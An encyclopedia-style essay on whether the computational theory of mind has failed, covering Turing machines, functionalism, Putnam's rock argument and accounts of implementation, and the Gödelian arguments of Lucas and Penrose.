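# Whether the computational theory of mind has failed

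## What computationalism claims and what its failure would mean

Computationalism, or the computational theory of mind, is the view that the mind is a computing system. Its defenders hold that reasoning, perceiving, planning and understanding speech are kinds of computation, or at least that nobody can explain them without computation. Thomas Hobbes identified thought with addition and subtraction in the seventeenth century, as Colombo and Piccinini recount in *The Computational Theory of Mind* (2023), but the idea became a scientific hypothesis only after mathematicians defined computation in the 1930s. During the 1960s and 1970s it was close to orthodoxy in cognitive science, the joint study of the mind by psychologists, linguists, philosophers and computer scientists.

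Colombo (2026), in *Computational Theory of Mind*, calls computationalism the main paradigm of cognitive science, but also lists critics who think it explains nothing or is the wrong way to study living creatures altogether. Part of the trouble is that computationalism is a cluster of positions rather than a single theory that could be right or wrong. According to Colombo, people who hold these positions agree that the mind is somehow computational, but disagree about what sort of computation it carries out and how much of the mind the claim covers.

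### Turing machines

An algorithm is a step-by-step procedure that answers every question of some kind, with instructions so explicit that following them takes no insight. Long division is an example. The mathematician Alan Turing wanted to prove that no algorithm could decide, for every formula of first-order logic, whether it is provable, so he had to define exactly what counts as an algorithm. *On Computable Numbers, with an Application to the Entscheidungsproblem* (Turing, 1936) starts from a person calculating with pencil and squared paper and reduces the work to its simplest steps.

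The result was the Turing machine. It has an endless tape of squares that each hold one symbol, a head that scans one square at a time, and a finite number of internal states. Its next step depends only on its current state and the symbol under the head. For each combination of the two, a finite table gives the symbol to write, the direction to move and the state to enter.

The table below defines a Turing machine that adds two whole numbers. It comes from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Turing Machines*, with the states renamed. A row of *n* + 1 ones stands for the number *n*, so zero is written as a single 1. A single 0 separates the two numbers, and blank squares also hold 0.

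| State | If the square holds 0 | If the square holds 1 |
|---|---|---|
| A | (never arises) | write 0, move right, go to B |
| B | write 1, move right, go to C | leave it, move right, stay in B |
| C | leave it, move right, go to D | leave it, move left, stay in C |
| D | (never arises) | write 0, move right, halt |

To add 1 and 1, the machine starts in state A on the leftmost 1. Bold type marks the square under the head.

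| Step | State | Tape |
|---|---|---|
| start | A | **1** 1 0 1 1 |
| 1 | B | 0 **1** 0 1 1 |
| 2 | B | 0 1 **0** 1 1 |
| 3 | C | 0 1 1 **1** 1 |
| 4 | C | 0 1 **1** 1 1 |
| 5 | C | 0 **1** 1 1 1 |
| 6 | C | **0** 1 1 1 1 |
| 7 | D | 0 **1** 1 1 1 |
| 8 | halt | 0 0 **1** 1 1 |

Three ones are left, which is the code for 2. The method is to fill the gap between the two rows and then erase the surplus ones. The table contains no reference to numbers; people interpret the marks as 1, 1 and 2.

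This machine can only add. But Turing also showed how to write out any machine's table as a string of letters, and he designed a universal machine that takes such a string on its tape and imitates the machine it describes. It finds the rule that matches the imitated machine's present state and symbol, writes out that machine's next situation, and repeats. Everyday computers are faster versions of the universal machine with limited memory. The Church–Turing thesis, also named after the logician Alonzo Church, is that whatever a person can calculate by following an algorithm, some Turing machine can calculate too. It is not a theorem, because "algorithm" is an informal notion, and Turing conceded that arguments for it must in the end appeal to intuition. His main argument was that a machine could copy each step of a person's calculation. A person can take in only so many symbols at a glance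 (two long rows of nines that differ by a single digit look the same), and can be in only a finite number of states of mind that are distinct enough not to be confused.

The Church–Turing thesis is about what people can calculate by rote, and it leaves open whether ordinary thinking works that way. Colombo and Piccinini stress that a machine's ability to mimic logical inference does not entail that people reason as the machine does. Computationalists make the further claim that ordinary thinking is a kind of computation.

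### From nerve nets to a language of thought

Warren McCulloch, a neurophysiologist, and Walter Pitts, a young mathematician, were the first to connect Turing machines explicitly with the mind. They wanted to explain how a mass of cells could reason. Their paper *A Logical Calculus of the Ideas Immanent in Nervous Activity* (1943) built on the finding that a neuron either fires or stays silent, so its firing can be treated as a proposition that is true or false at a given moment. A neuron that fires only when two others have both just fired computes "and". With a lower threshold it computes "or", and a connection that blocks firing provides "not". McCulloch and Pitts proved that every net without loops has an equivalent logical formula, and that every formula of a certain class has a matching net.

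McCulloch and Pitts used an illusion as one of their examples. A cold object feels warm if it touches the skin for an instant, but only cold if it stays there. In their net, the neuron for felt warmth fires if the warmth receptor fired one step earlier, or if the cold receptor fired three steps earlier but not two. The neuron for felt cold fires only if the cold receptor fired at both of the last two steps. Six neurons, counting the two receptors, are enough to produce the illusion. McCulloch and Pitts added that such nets, if given a tape and the means to read and write on it, compute exactly the numbers that Turing machines compute. This made it credible that cells could carry out logic. It was much weaker evidence that brains do, because the neurons in the proofs were deliberately simplified. For nets that learn, McCulloch and Pitts substituted fictitious nets with fixed connections, and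 they warned that this formal equivalence did not explain learning.

They also left open what makes a state of such a system a pain or a belief. Philosophers of the time had two main answers. Logical behaviourists identified a mental state with dispositions to behave, but a single belief has no characteristic behaviour; whether somebody who expects rain takes an umbrella depends on what else they believe and want. Identity theorists equated each kind of mental state with a kind of brain state. Hilary Putnam argued, in a passage discussed in the University of Notre Dame's *Putnam on identity theory*, that identity theory fails if even one psychological term applies to both a mammal and an octopus but the physical state behind it differs in the two animals. The possibility that the same kind of mental state can occur in different kinds of physical system is called multiple realisability. Colombo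 reports doubts about its empirical plausibility, which would extend to computationalism because different materials can carry out the same computation.

In *The Nature of Mental States* (1967), Putnam proposed that pain is a functional state of the whole organism. The general doctrine, functionalism, defines a mental state by its causal role: what causes it, what it causes, and how it interacts with other mental states. Putnam modeled that role mathematically with a probabilistic automaton, which is like a Turing machine except that it moves between states with fixed probabilities. The automaton also has sensory inputs and motor outputs. On this view, called machine functionalism, an organism is in pain when it is in a certain state of its machine table, whatever it is made of. This view solved both the octopus problem and the umbrella problem, though Putnam later rejected it.

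In 1972 Ned Block and Jerry Fodor pointed out a weakness in the machine-table version of computationalism. A machine table has a finite list of states, but a person with unlimited time and memory could think any number of different thoughts. Thoughts also come in families, so anyone who can think that John loves Mary can think that Mary loves John. Two entries in a machine table have no parts in common, so the table doesn't explain why a thinker who has one should have the other.

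Fodor's remedy, in *The Language of Thought* (1975), was in effect to move thoughts from the machine's states to its tape. He supposed that people think in an inner code, Mentalese, with a finite vocabulary and rules for combining its words. Its expressions are mental representations, inner states that stand for something and can be accurate or inaccurate. To believe that John loves Mary is to stand in a certain relation to a Mentalese sentence made up of JOHN, LOVES and MARY. The rules allow a finite vocabulary to yield an unlimited number of thoughts, and a thinker who has the parts of this sentence can rearrange them to think that Mary loves John. The theory also addressed an old philosophical question, how the content of a thought could affect what a body does. The shape of a symbol can drive a mechanism, and if the rules for handling shapes respect what the symbols mean, as the rules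 of valid inference do, thoughts can have effects through their form. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Computational Theory of Mind* lists this among the basic philosophical arguments for computationalism.

### The versions, and the levels at which they compete

Classical computationalism, whose best-known form is Fodor's theory, holds that thinking is the manipulation of structured, sentence-like symbols according to rules. It is most convincing as an account of logic, mathematics and language. Many classical models are production systems, made up of thousands of rules of the form "if this condition holds, do that".

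Connectionism, which revived in the 1980s, models the mind as a network of simple units. Each unit multiplies each incoming signal by the strength of its connection, adds up the results, and passes on a value that depends on the total. A learning procedure adjusts the strengths until the network's outputs come close to the right ones. Typically a pattern across many units, rather than a single unit, stands for "John". Fodor and Zenon Pylyshyn objected in 1988 that such a network either implements a classical system, and so is no rival to it, or fails to explain why people who can think one thought can also think related ones. Connectionists have answered that networks can reproduce this ability without a classical design, or that people's thinking is less systematic than the objection assumes.

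Computational neuroscientists have a third version, which starts from recordings of nerve cells. Some of them argue that the brain's computing is neither digital, like a Turing machine's, nor analogue, which would mean it operates on smoothly varying quantities. A neuron's output is discrete because it fires only when its input passes a threshold, but its pulses form patterns in continuous time.

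These versions overlap more than their supporters suggest. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Computational Theory of Mind* notes that researchers run neural networks on digital computers, and that a digital computer is itself a network of logic gates of the kind McCulloch and Pitts described.

One way to sort out such disputes is to use the three levels that the vision scientist David Marr set out in *Vision* (1982). The top level is the problem a system solves, the middle level is the representations and procedure it uses to solve it, and the bottom level is the physical mechanism that carries out the procedure. For the adding machine above, the top level is addition, the middle level is rows of ones and the trick of filling the gap, and the bottom level is ink on paper or charge in a chip. A pocket calculator shares only the top level with it. Discovering that a calculator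 works in binary would refute the theory that its procedure uses rows of ones, but would give no reason to doubt that it adds. Classical theorists and connectionists often agree about the problem that a mind solves and disagree about the procedure.

Computationalists usually do not claim that the brain is a programmable digital computer, though slogans to that effect are common. An earlier version of the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Computational Theory of Mind* did present computationalism as the view that the mind literally is a digital computer, but only in a special sense of "computer". Still, the objection that brains are not general-purpose programmable machines does not count against the usual view. Chalmers (2012), in *A Computational Foundation for the Study of Cognition*, written in 1993, notes that a computer must be able to run many different computations, whereas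 cognitive science needs only the claim that the brain carries out some complex ones. Most Turing machines, such as one that only adds, are not programmable either. No one takes Turing's exact design as a model of the mind, and classical theorists allow finite memory, parallel steps, an element of chance, and sensory input.

### Two claims, and how far they reach

Chalmers distinguishes two theses that are central to this debate. One is the sufficiency claim, which holds that physically carrying out the right computation is enough to have a mind. Chalmers contrasts thinking with digestion. The stages of digestion follow a pattern, and a computer could go through states with the same pattern without digesting anything. According to the sufficiency claim, thinking is different, because anything that goes through the right pattern thinks. Those who extend this claim to conscious experience are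 computational functionalists. In a 2011 note, Chalmers treats the claim as holding under the actual laws of nature, and allows that under other laws the same organisation might exist without consciousness.

The explanatory claim is that computation is a necessary and important part of explaining most mental capacities. Useful computer models are not enough to establish this claim. Simulating memory does not show that memory is a computation, just as simulating a storm does not show that storms compute. The claim leaves room for other kinds of explanation. In Chalmers's version, computation supplies the general framework, and biology and the environment add to it.

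A person can hold either thesis without the other. Someone might believe that the brain's computations explain how people parse sentences, yet doubt that a silicon chip performing the same computations would understand anything, perhaps because a mind also needs living tissue. Someone else might believe that a neuron-by-neuron simulation of a brain would have a mind, but find it useless as a psychological explanation because it would be as hard to understand as the brain.

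Versions of the theory also differ in scope. Some theorists have restricted it to cognition and left the emotions out, according to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy. Allen Newell and Herbert Simon, who built early problem-solving programs, did not account for the senses or movement in computational terms. Fodor came to hold nearly the opposite view, that perception and other specialised processes are computations but general reasoning is not. A single counterexample would refute the claim that all mental capacities are computational, but not the claim that most are.

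### Four possible verdicts

Critics who announce that computationalism has failed can mean at least four things, and each needs its own kind of finding.

They may mean that it is false. The sufficiency claim is that there is *some* computation such that anything that carries it out has a mind. An example of one program that runs without understanding shows only that this program was not the right one. A refutation has to show that no computation could be enough. The explanatory claim would be false if most mental capacities turned out to be beyond any computation, or if a rival science explained them without mentioning computation. Chalmers lists three discoveries that would refute even his very broad version: laws of physics that no computation can capture and that make a difference to thinking, mental abilities that depend on infinitely precise quantities, or a non-physical substance behind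 thought whose workings are uncomputable.

Another possible verdict is that computationalism is true of less than its founders claimed. A mixed record would support this verdict if computation explained some capacities well and there were a principled reason, beyond slow progress, why it could not explain others. So would a finding that counted against only one version of the theory. For example, evidence that the brain contains nothing like sentences would seriously damage Fodor's version but have little effect on connectionist ones. A sound argument against the sufficiency claim that left the explanatory claim intact would also support the narrower verdict.

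The theory may instead be unproved, and the work harder than expected. The evidence for this verdict is mostly the absence of expected results. Researchers in the 1950s and 1960s expected thinking machines within a few years. Fodor's programme needs a well-confirmed account of how neurons carry out Turing-style computation, and according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry there still is none. A missed deadline counts against the theory only so far as the theory gave grounds for the forecast, which is often hard to establish afterwards. This verdict would remain distinct from refutation as long as there was no good argument that the remaining problems are insoluble and some progress continued. If progress stopped for long enough while a rival approach moved ahead, the two verdicts would become harder to tell apart.

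The last possibility is that computationalism is too vague to test. That would be the case if no finding could count against it, either because every physical object computes, including the walls and buckets of water that Colombo mentions, or because its defenders stretch the word "computation" to cover any mechanism. Chalmers deliberately comes close to the second. His "minimal computationalism" is compatible with connectionism, with models that describe thinking by equations for continuous change, and even with the theories of the psychologist James Gibson, whose followers mostly reject talk of inner processing. He grants that it is not a bold empirical hypothesis, though the three discoveries above keep it from being empty. The bolder versions, with their sentence-like symbols or explicit rules, are much easier to test, and he suspects that all of them are false. Some defenders respond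 to the charge of vagueness by treating computationalism as a research tradition, which people can judge by its results even when it is too loose to be true or false.

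## Proofs that any object computes anything, and what computing requires

Putnam, who turned against his own machine functionalism, gave a precise version of the suspicion that computationalism is too vague to be wrong. An appendix to his book *Representation and Reality* (1988) contains a proof that every ordinary open system realises every abstract finite automaton. In the simplest case, a finite automaton is a Turing machine without its tape, which leaves a finite list of states and a rule that gives the next state for each. An open system is one that its surroundings can influence, which includes practically everything. Later writers call realisation "implementation", the relation between an abstract computation and a physical system that carries it out. If Putnam was right, a rock implements every finite automaton, including whichever one computationalists credit with producing a mind.

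### Putnam's rock and Searle's wall

Putnam did not spell out what implementation requires. Chalmers (1996), in *Does a Rock Implement Every Finite-State Automaton?*, reconstructs the definition that Putnam's proof needs. There must be a mapping that pairs the object's physical states with the automaton's states, and each physical state must cause the object to move into a state paired with the automaton's correct next state.

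Putnam's example is an automaton with two states, A and B, that alternates between them and has no input or output. To show that any object, such as a rock, implements it from 12:00 to 12:07, he starts from the physical premise that the rock is never in exactly the same total state twice. A total state includes every physical detail, and light and gravity from changing surroundings keep altering these details. He calls the range of total states the rock passes through in the first minute s1, the range for the second minute s2, and so on up to s7. Since no total state recurs, the seven ranges do not overlap.

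Next, we group the rock's states. Let *a* be the condition of being in s1, s3, s5 or s7, and let *b* be the condition of being in s2, s4 or s6. The rock goes through *a, b, a, b, a, b, a*, which matches the sequence the automaton requires when we pair *a* with A and *b* with B. The last column of the table changes only the grouping to match the same rock to a different automaton, which cycles through three states.

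| Minute starting at | Range of physical states | Two-state automaton | Three-state automaton |
|---|---|---|---|
| 12:00 | s1 | A | P |
| 12:01 | s2 | B | Q |
| 12:02 | s3 | A | R |
| 12:03 | s4 | B | P |
| 12:04 | s5 | A | Q |
| 12:05 | s6 | B | R |
| 12:06 | s7 | A | P |

The definition also requires causation. Putnam argued that the rock meets this requirement because a being with unlimited mathematical ability could deduce from the laws of nature that the rock would go into *b*, if it knew that the rock was in *a* and knew every outside influence on it from then on. The method works for any automaton of this kind and any object that never repeats a total state.

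In 1990 the philosopher John Searle reached a similar conclusion with a much less technical argument. He argued that physics has no computational properties of its own, so what an object computes depends on how somebody interprets it. Under the right interpretation, he said, the wall behind him was running WordStar, a word-processing program. An older example, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Computation in Physical Systems* traces to Ian Hinckfuss, is a pail of water. So much happens in it at the microscopic scale that some of the activity might briefly happen to match a human being's program.

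### Why the strong thesis does damage and the mild one does not

Unlimited pancomputationalism is the view that every physical system performs every computation. It would undermine the sufficiency claim, because if the right computation is enough for a mind, then a rock would have every kind of mind. Mark Bishop's "Dancing with Pixies" argument uses this against conscious machines. Bishop and Nasuto (2026) restate it in *From Maps to Metabolism*, arguing that anyone who thinks computation determines what is conscious must accept that clouds, rivers and the economy have experiences. Since hardly anyone will accept that, they conclude that computation does not determine what is conscious.

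The explanatory claim would also fail, though less obviously. If the brain runs a sentence-parsing program only in the sense that a brick also runs it, then we learn nothing about the brain from being told that it runs the program. Computer science would have a similar problem, because the differences between fast and slow algorithms, or between powerful and weak machines, would no longer correspond to anything in the hardware.

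A milder thesis, limited pancomputationalism, is that every physical system computes something, and that its objective properties determine what. This does not make computationalism trivial, because a rock and a laptop could both compute and still differ entirely in what they compute. Similarly, everything has a chemical composition, but chemistry is informative because compositions differ. Chalmers readily accepts the milder thesis, since any object implements an automaton with a single state.

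Some philosophers still think this account counts too many things as computing. Engineers work hard to build things that compute, so it seems odd to say that hurricanes compute without anyone designing them to. Piccinini has added that any moderately complex system fits indefinitely many computational descriptions, at finer and coarser levels of detail, and it seems wrong to say that a brain performs all of those computations. These objections matter for how people use the word "computer", but their main consequence for the theory of mind is that the slogan "thinking is computation" is uninformative until somebody says which computation.

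### What the rock would have done

Nobody can use Putnam's mapping to learn anything about the rock. The question of whether the rock will be in *a* or *b* at 12:08 has no answer until someone decides which group its new state belongs to. Jack Copeland raised this objection in 1996. He argued that in a genuine case of computing, one first decides which physical states count as which symbols, then keeps that mapping fixed and uses the computation to predict what the system will do. Putnam fitted his mapping to a run that had already finished, so the match came from his choices rather than from the rock.

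Copeland and Chalmers also raised a second objection, now the standard one. An automaton's table covers what the machine would do in each state, whether or not it ever gets there. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy illustrates this with a rock that warms up in the morning sun. If its temperature is labeled 0 at first, 1 a degree later, 0 a degree after that and so on, the rock seems to alternate between two states. But if the rock had been at the first temperature in the evening, it would have cooled. The sun drives the sequence, and being in a "0" state doesn't tend to bring about a "1" state. So accounts of implementation that require such counterfactuals to hold, or that require one state to cause the next, exclude the rock.

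Chalmers finds two failures in Putnam's proof. The first concerns the steps the rock takes. If a gust of wind had hit it at 12:03, it might have gone into a state outside both groups. Putnam's all-knowing calculator can rule this out only because it already knows every influence that will reach the rock during the next minute, which makes predicting the next state trivial. The second concerns steps the rock does not take. If the automaton's table also has a rule leading from C to D, the rock must have a state corresponding to C that *would* lead to one corresponding to D, but Putnam's construction matches no physical state to C. At best the rock matches a trace, the record of one run. A trace is like a film of a chess program's game, which shows the same moves whatever an opponent does, whereas the program would have replied differently to different moves.

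Bishop's rejoinder, *Counterfactuals cannot count* (2002), concedes some of this and defends a weaker conclusion than Putnam's, that over a finite period every open system implements the trace of an automaton's run. "Dancing with Pixies" can start from this weaker result, but then it also needs the premise that a trace is enough for experience. That premise is the subject of thought experiments about replayed brains, and Putnam's proof does not support it.

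### Clocks, dials and automata with parts

Chalmers then repaired the proof himself. He supposed that the rock contains a clock, meaning any part that reliably goes through a sequence of different states whatever happens around it, and a dial, meaning any part that stays in whichever position it is put. Scratches on the surface can serve as the dial. For an automaton in which A and B alternate and C and D alternate, the successive clock states count as A, B, A, B when the dial is in position 1, and as C, D, C, D when it is in position 2. Every counterfactual now holds. For example, whenever the rock is in a state that counts as C, it goes next into one that counts as D, no matter how it got there. If the clock never runs out, any object with a clock and a dial implements every automaton that has no input.

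So requiring counterfactuals is not enough on its own. Chalmers attributed the problem to the use of automata without input, which can only follow a fixed sequence of states that ends in a loop. A wind-up toy or a videotape of somebody's life could do the same. Thinking involves being able to proceed in different ways depending on what happens.

Requiring an object to handle inputs limits these proofs less than one might hope. Putnam's second result, for automata with inputs and outputs, is that any object that gives the right outputs implements every automaton with the same outputs. His argument again ignores counterfactuals, and Chalmers again shows how to repair it. He adds a dial to the object and a memory that enters a different state for every possible sequence of inputs. Each memory state then has only one possible history, so anyone can pair it with the state the automaton would have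 reached after that history.

By this reasoning, a machine that prints 0 whatever number it receives would, if given a dial and an input memory, implement a machine that checks whether the number is prime and then prints 0 either way. In Chalmers's version, any two people who behave alike would have the same mental life if each carried a video camera and had a dial in their pocket. Functionalism would then almost reduce to behaviourism, although much of its appeal came from being an improvement on it.

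Chalmers's solution is the combinatorial-state automaton. Each of its states is a row of components, like the squares on a Turing machine's tape, whereas a state of an ordinary finite automaton has no parts. A rule determines each component's next value from the input and the present values of the components. An object implements the automaton only if each component has its own physical region and every possible combination of values would lead to the right successor. Three on-off components have eight combinations, but 300 have about 10^90, more than there are atoms in the observable universe, and the object would have to move to the right next state from each one.

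Putnam's trick still works in principle, but the storage it requires grows exponentially. To leave room for regrouping, each component would have to store a record of all the components at the previous step. With three components, the records triple in length at each step, so after a hundred steps they are about 5 × 10^47 times as long as at the start. For an automaton as complicated as a brain, the records would no longer fit in the universe after a fraction of a second of brain activity.

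This ends the threat of triviality for anything that could physically exist, but Chalmers admits that some problems remain. The exponentially growing impostors are logically possible. He thinks they should not count, but excluding them takes a further condition, perhaps that a single uniform mechanism produces each transition. Requiring a separate region for each component is also too strict, since ordinary computers move the contents of a variable from one part of memory to another. And one object could implement several suitable automata at once, in which case it would have several minds. Chalmers accepts that two minds might share one computer, but Shagrir argues that such cases undermine the sufficiency claim.

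In 2024, Neal Anderson and Piccinini proposed a condition that targets what makes Putnam's trick work. Under this condition, a physical state should reveal no more about the course of a computation than the abstract state it stands for. Learning that the automaton is in state A doesn't tell us how many times it has been in A, but learning that the rock is in s5 tells us that this is the fifth minute and the third A. So the rock fails the condition, and so does the version with the clock, because its clock shows how far the run has got.

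*Computation in Context* (2024) reports that few philosophers now accept the radical conclusion of Putnam's proof, and that most add some general condition on implementation. Schweizer, an exception, keeps the simple mapping definition and still defends the computational theory of mind.

### Functions and meanings

Accounts that rely on causes alone still let every object compute something. Two other families of account try to be more selective.

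On the mechanistic account, a system computes only if it is a mechanism with the function of computing. Piccinini's *Computing Mechanisms* defines a computing mechanism as one whose function is to produce strings of symbols from other strings, and possibly from its own internal states, by a general rule. Later versions replace strings with states whose differences matter to the process but whose material does not. Rocks and hurricanes don't compute, because their parts have no functions. The stomach has a function, but it doesn't compute either, because it depends on particular chemicals. The account also allows for error. If a faulty calculator shows 5 for 2 + 2, it has miscomputed on the mechanistic account, whereas a causal theorist has to say that it has correctly computed some other function.

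The mechanistic account requires nature to contain functions. A designer's intentions can give an artefact its function. For brains, Marcin Miłkowski appeals to natural selection, arguing that a mechanism has a computational function because of what it contributed to survival. A molecule-for-molecule copy of a brain that formed by accident would have no such history, so on a strict version of this view it would compute nothing, though it would behave like the original. This is a problem for anyone who holds that computation is enough for a mind. It matters less to the claim that computation explains cognition, which is what mechanists mainly defend.

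Semantic accounts start from Jerry Fodor's slogan that there is no computation without representation. In *The Nature of Physical Computation* (2022), Shagrir defends a version on which laptops and nervous systems compute because their states have meaning, unlike those of stomachs, hurricanes and rocks. This fits most people's judgments about which things compute. But mathematicians define computation without mentioning meaning, and the adding machine in the previous section follows its table whether or not the ones stand for numbers. A semantic theorist also needs an independent account of what gives a state its meaning. If a state gets its meaning from somebody interpreting it, Searle's wall could count as computing too, because somebody could interpret its states. And computationalists who hoped to explain meaning by computation would be arguing in a circle if they used meaning to define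 computation.

### The abstraction fallacy

The dispute revived in 2026, this time over conscious machines. In *The Abstraction Fallacy*, Lerchner (2026), a researcher at Google DeepMind, argues that computation could never produce consciousness because it presupposes a conscious being. Implementing a computation requires a mapping from physical states to abstract ones. On Lerchner's view, physics can supply stable states, such as a transistor holding steady at 5 volts, but not an alphabet, because someone has to decide that all the slightly different voltages around 5 count as the symbol 1. Lerchner calls this someone the mapmaker and holds that it must have experiences, since the concepts that symbols stand for come from experience. The fallacy, for Lerchner, is to derive the mapmaker from the computation, which already depends on the mapmaker.

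Lerchner also uses the argument against Piccinini's mechanistic account. If a device steps through a fixed series of voltages, the series can be decoded as a melody with one key, as the same melody backwards with another, and as a list of share prices with a third, and nothing in the device favours any of these readings.

Bishop and Nasuto illustrate the point with a logic gate that outputs 5 volts if both its inputs are at 5 volts, and 0 otherwise. The gate computes "and" if 5 volts means "true", but "or" if 0 volts means "true". They grant that natural selection can give a mechanism a function without any observer. But selection, they argue, favours mechanisms that help an organism survive, and does not give them a unique computational description. Someone still has to choose which physical states count, where the system ends, and which transitions correspond to which.

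The best reply distinguishes between these choices. In *Intrinsic Computational Functionalism*, Ma and Kanai (2026) concede that the observer chooses the labels. Calling 5 volts "true", or calling a voltage a musical note, changes nothing that the device does or would do, so labels are irrelevant to the computationalist's case. The "and" and "or" readings of the gate give the same output voltage for every input voltage, so they describe the same causal organisation. Bishop and Nasuto themselves note that the number of consistent readings shrinks as a system grows more complex.

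An experiment can show that a grouping of physical states is wrong, so the choice of grouping is not arbitrary in the way that a choice of label is. If somebody claims that a circuit responds alike to 4.9 and 5.1 volts, an engineer can apply each voltage and see what the next transistor does. Lerchner attributes the grouping of nearby voltages to the mapmaker, but the next transistor switches the same way for both whether or not anyone is watching. Bishop and Nasuto would answer that passing such tests makes a description adequate without making it part of the object. But the same could be said of describing the heart as a pump, and hearts pumped blood before anyone described them.

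Lerchner's argument is strongest as a point about the word "computation". If the word means symbols that somebody understands, then computation by definition requires somebody to understand them. Ma and Kanai allow that readers who use the word that way may want another name for their view. But the substantive question is whether a certain causal organisation is enough for a mind, and renaming the view doesn't answer it. Lerchner's other main argument, that a simulated chloroplast makes no glucose, does address that question, but it doesn't depend on observers.

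Part of the objection survives. One of the readings Lerchner lists treats the voltages as noise because the observer has grouped them more coarsely or finely, which changes more than the labels. Ma and Kanai propose that the system's own dynamics should determine the right level of detail, which might be the level at which setting the present state gives the most information about the next. They admit that researchers must first choose the system's boundary and variables on theoretical grounds, and that different measures may select different levels.

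This is no problem for the explanatory claim. A heart is a pump, an electrical oscillator and a gland that releases hormones, and physiologists use whichever description suits their question. The sufficiency claim is harder to defend, because whether a creature is in pain cannot depend on which level of detail a theorist finds useful. Its defenders have to say which level counts and why, or accept that one brain may have as many minds as it has levels with the right organisation.

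## Arguments from Gödel's incompleteness theorem

Putnam's rock argument suggested that computing might be too easy to explain anything. The best-known mathematical argument against computationalism is instead meant to show that minds can do something no Turing machine can. It starts from two theorems that the logician Kurt Gödel published in 1931.

### The two theorems

A formal system is a set of axioms and rules of inference so exact that a computer could check any proof in it. The standard example is Peano arithmetic, which covers addition, multiplication and reasoning about all the whole numbers. A system is consistent if it never proves both a statement and its negation, and sound if everything it proves is true.

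The first incompleteness theorem is that any consistent formal system with enough arithmetic has some arithmetical statement that it can neither prove nor disprove. The second is that no such system can prove the arithmetical statement expressing its own consistency.

Gödel gave every formula and every proof a code number. Checking whether the number *y* codes a proof of formula number *x* is then a calculation, so arithmetic can express it. Let D(*x*) be the formula "no number codes a proof of the formula that results from putting *x* into formula number *x*", and let *d* be its code number. Putting *d* into D gives a formula G, which is true exactly if the system contains no proof of the formula that results from putting *d* into formula number *d*. Since formula number *d* is D, that formula is G itself.

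Suppose the system F proved G. Some number would code the proof, and F could verify this by calculation, so F would also prove that G has a proof, which is the denial of G. Therefore, if F is consistent, it does not prove G, and G is true. (Ruling out a proof of G's denial takes a slightly stronger assumption, or a cleverer sentence that Barkley Rosser found later.) Feferman (1995) stresses in *Penrose's Gödelian Argument* that Peano arithmetic can reproduce this reasoning and prove "if F is consistent, then G". The second incompleteness theorem follows, because if F is consistent, it cannot prove its own consistency without also proving G.

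Any machine that prints out mathematical statements corresponds to a formal system, and the reverse, so both theorems apply to Turing machines.

### Lucas's game with the mechanist

The Oxford philosopher J. R. Lucas argued in *Minds, Machines and Goedel* (1961) that Gödel's incompleteness theorem refuted mechanism, the view that minds can be explained as machines. His argument runs as follows.

1. A machine has a finite set of built-in assumptions and types of operation, so the statements it can produce as true are the theorems of some formal system.
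2. If the machine is consistent and can do simple arithmetic, that system has a Gödel sentence, which the machine cannot produce as true.
3. A human being can follow Gödel's reasoning and see that the sentence is true.
4. So for every such machine there is something that a mind can do and the machine cannot.
5. So no machine is a complete model of the mind.

A mechanist could add the missing sentence to the machine as an axiom, but the enlarged machine has a new Gödel sentence. Building in a procedure that keeps adding such sentences does not help, because the procedure is a finite rule and the machine that includes it still has a Gödel sentence. Lucas compared the dispute to a game in which the mechanist has to name a specific machine and Lucas then finds its fault. He allowed that machines might reproduce any particular piece of mind-like behaviour, and denied only that one machine could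 reproduce all of it. Even a sound version of his argument would therefore leave the explanatory claim largely intact.

Alan Turing (1950) had already discussed the objection, replying that nobody had offered any proof that the human intellect is free of such limits. He added that people give wrong answers too often to take much pride in catching out a machine, and that whoever scores this "petty triumph" over one machine may lose to another. Lucas had a good answer to the last point. The question is whether a mind is the same as some machine, not which of them is cleverer, and a single difference is enough to show that they are not the same. But he still had to show that there is a difference, and that depends on step 3.

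### The missing premise

Gödel's reasoning establishes only that G is true *if F is consistent*, and F can prove that conditional too. To establish something the machine cannot, a person must also know that F is consistent. Chalmers (1995) argues in *Minds, Machines, and Mathematics* that if our reasoning were some sound system F, we should expect to be able to prove the conditional but not to establish that F is consistent. Nothing Lucas cites shows that our situation is different.

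Most mathematicians are confident that Peano arithmetic is consistent, but step 3 requires Lucas to have the same confidence about every consistent machine that a mechanist might name. Koellner (2018), in *On the Question of Whether the Mind Can Be Mechanized, I*, gives the example of Peano arithmetic with the Riemann hypothesis, a famous conjecture about prime numbers, as an extra axiom. The hypothesis is equivalent to the claim that a certain search for a counterexample never succeeds. If there were a counterexample, it could be verified in Peano arithmetic, so the enlarged system is consistent only if the hypothesis is true. When Koellner wrote, nobody knew whether the hypothesis was true, so nobody knew whether this system was consistent. Someone who could judge the consistency of every system could settle every problem of this form, which no machine can do. Assuming from the start that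 humans have this power therefore assumes the conclusion that the mind is not a machine.

Lucas saw that his argument required human minds to be consistent. Putnam had suggested to him that people are inconsistent machines. Lucas answered that an inconsistent system proves everything, whereas people reject most statements and give up a belief when they find that it leads to a contradiction. He regarded their inconsistencies as slips, like the occasional malfunction of a machine. He also held that a mind can assert its own consistency by informal argument, which Gödel's theorem does not rule out.

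Even if all this is right, knowing that I am consistent lets me conclude that F is consistent only if I also know that F is the machine I am. In *Shadows of the mind, by Roger Penrose*, a review of a later book on the subject, Putnam (1995) identified a confusion between the ordinary statement that mathematicians' methods are consistent and the enormously complicated arithmetical statement that Gödel's construction would yield from a program for those methods. A person could be sure of the first and have no idea about the second.

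### Penrose's case against an unrecognisable algorithm

The mathematical physicist Roger Penrose revived the argument in *The Emperor's New Mind* (1989) and defended it in *Shadows of the Mind* (1994). The later book uses a version of the theorem that goes back to Turing. Suppose a procedure A examines computations and stops only if it has established that the one it is examining will run for ever. All the computations that take a single number as input can be numbered, and A can examine computation *n* running on input *n*. This is itself a computation with a single input, so it has a number, *k*. When A examines computation *k* on input *k*, it is examining its own run. If A stopped, it would have concluded, falsely, that this run never stops. So if A is sound, the run never stops, which we can see but A cannot establish.

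Penrose concluded that human mathematicians do not discover truths by using an algorithm that they can know to be sound. Chalmers, Putnam and Koellner all accept this. But mathematicians could still be using a sound algorithm without being able to recognise it as sound.

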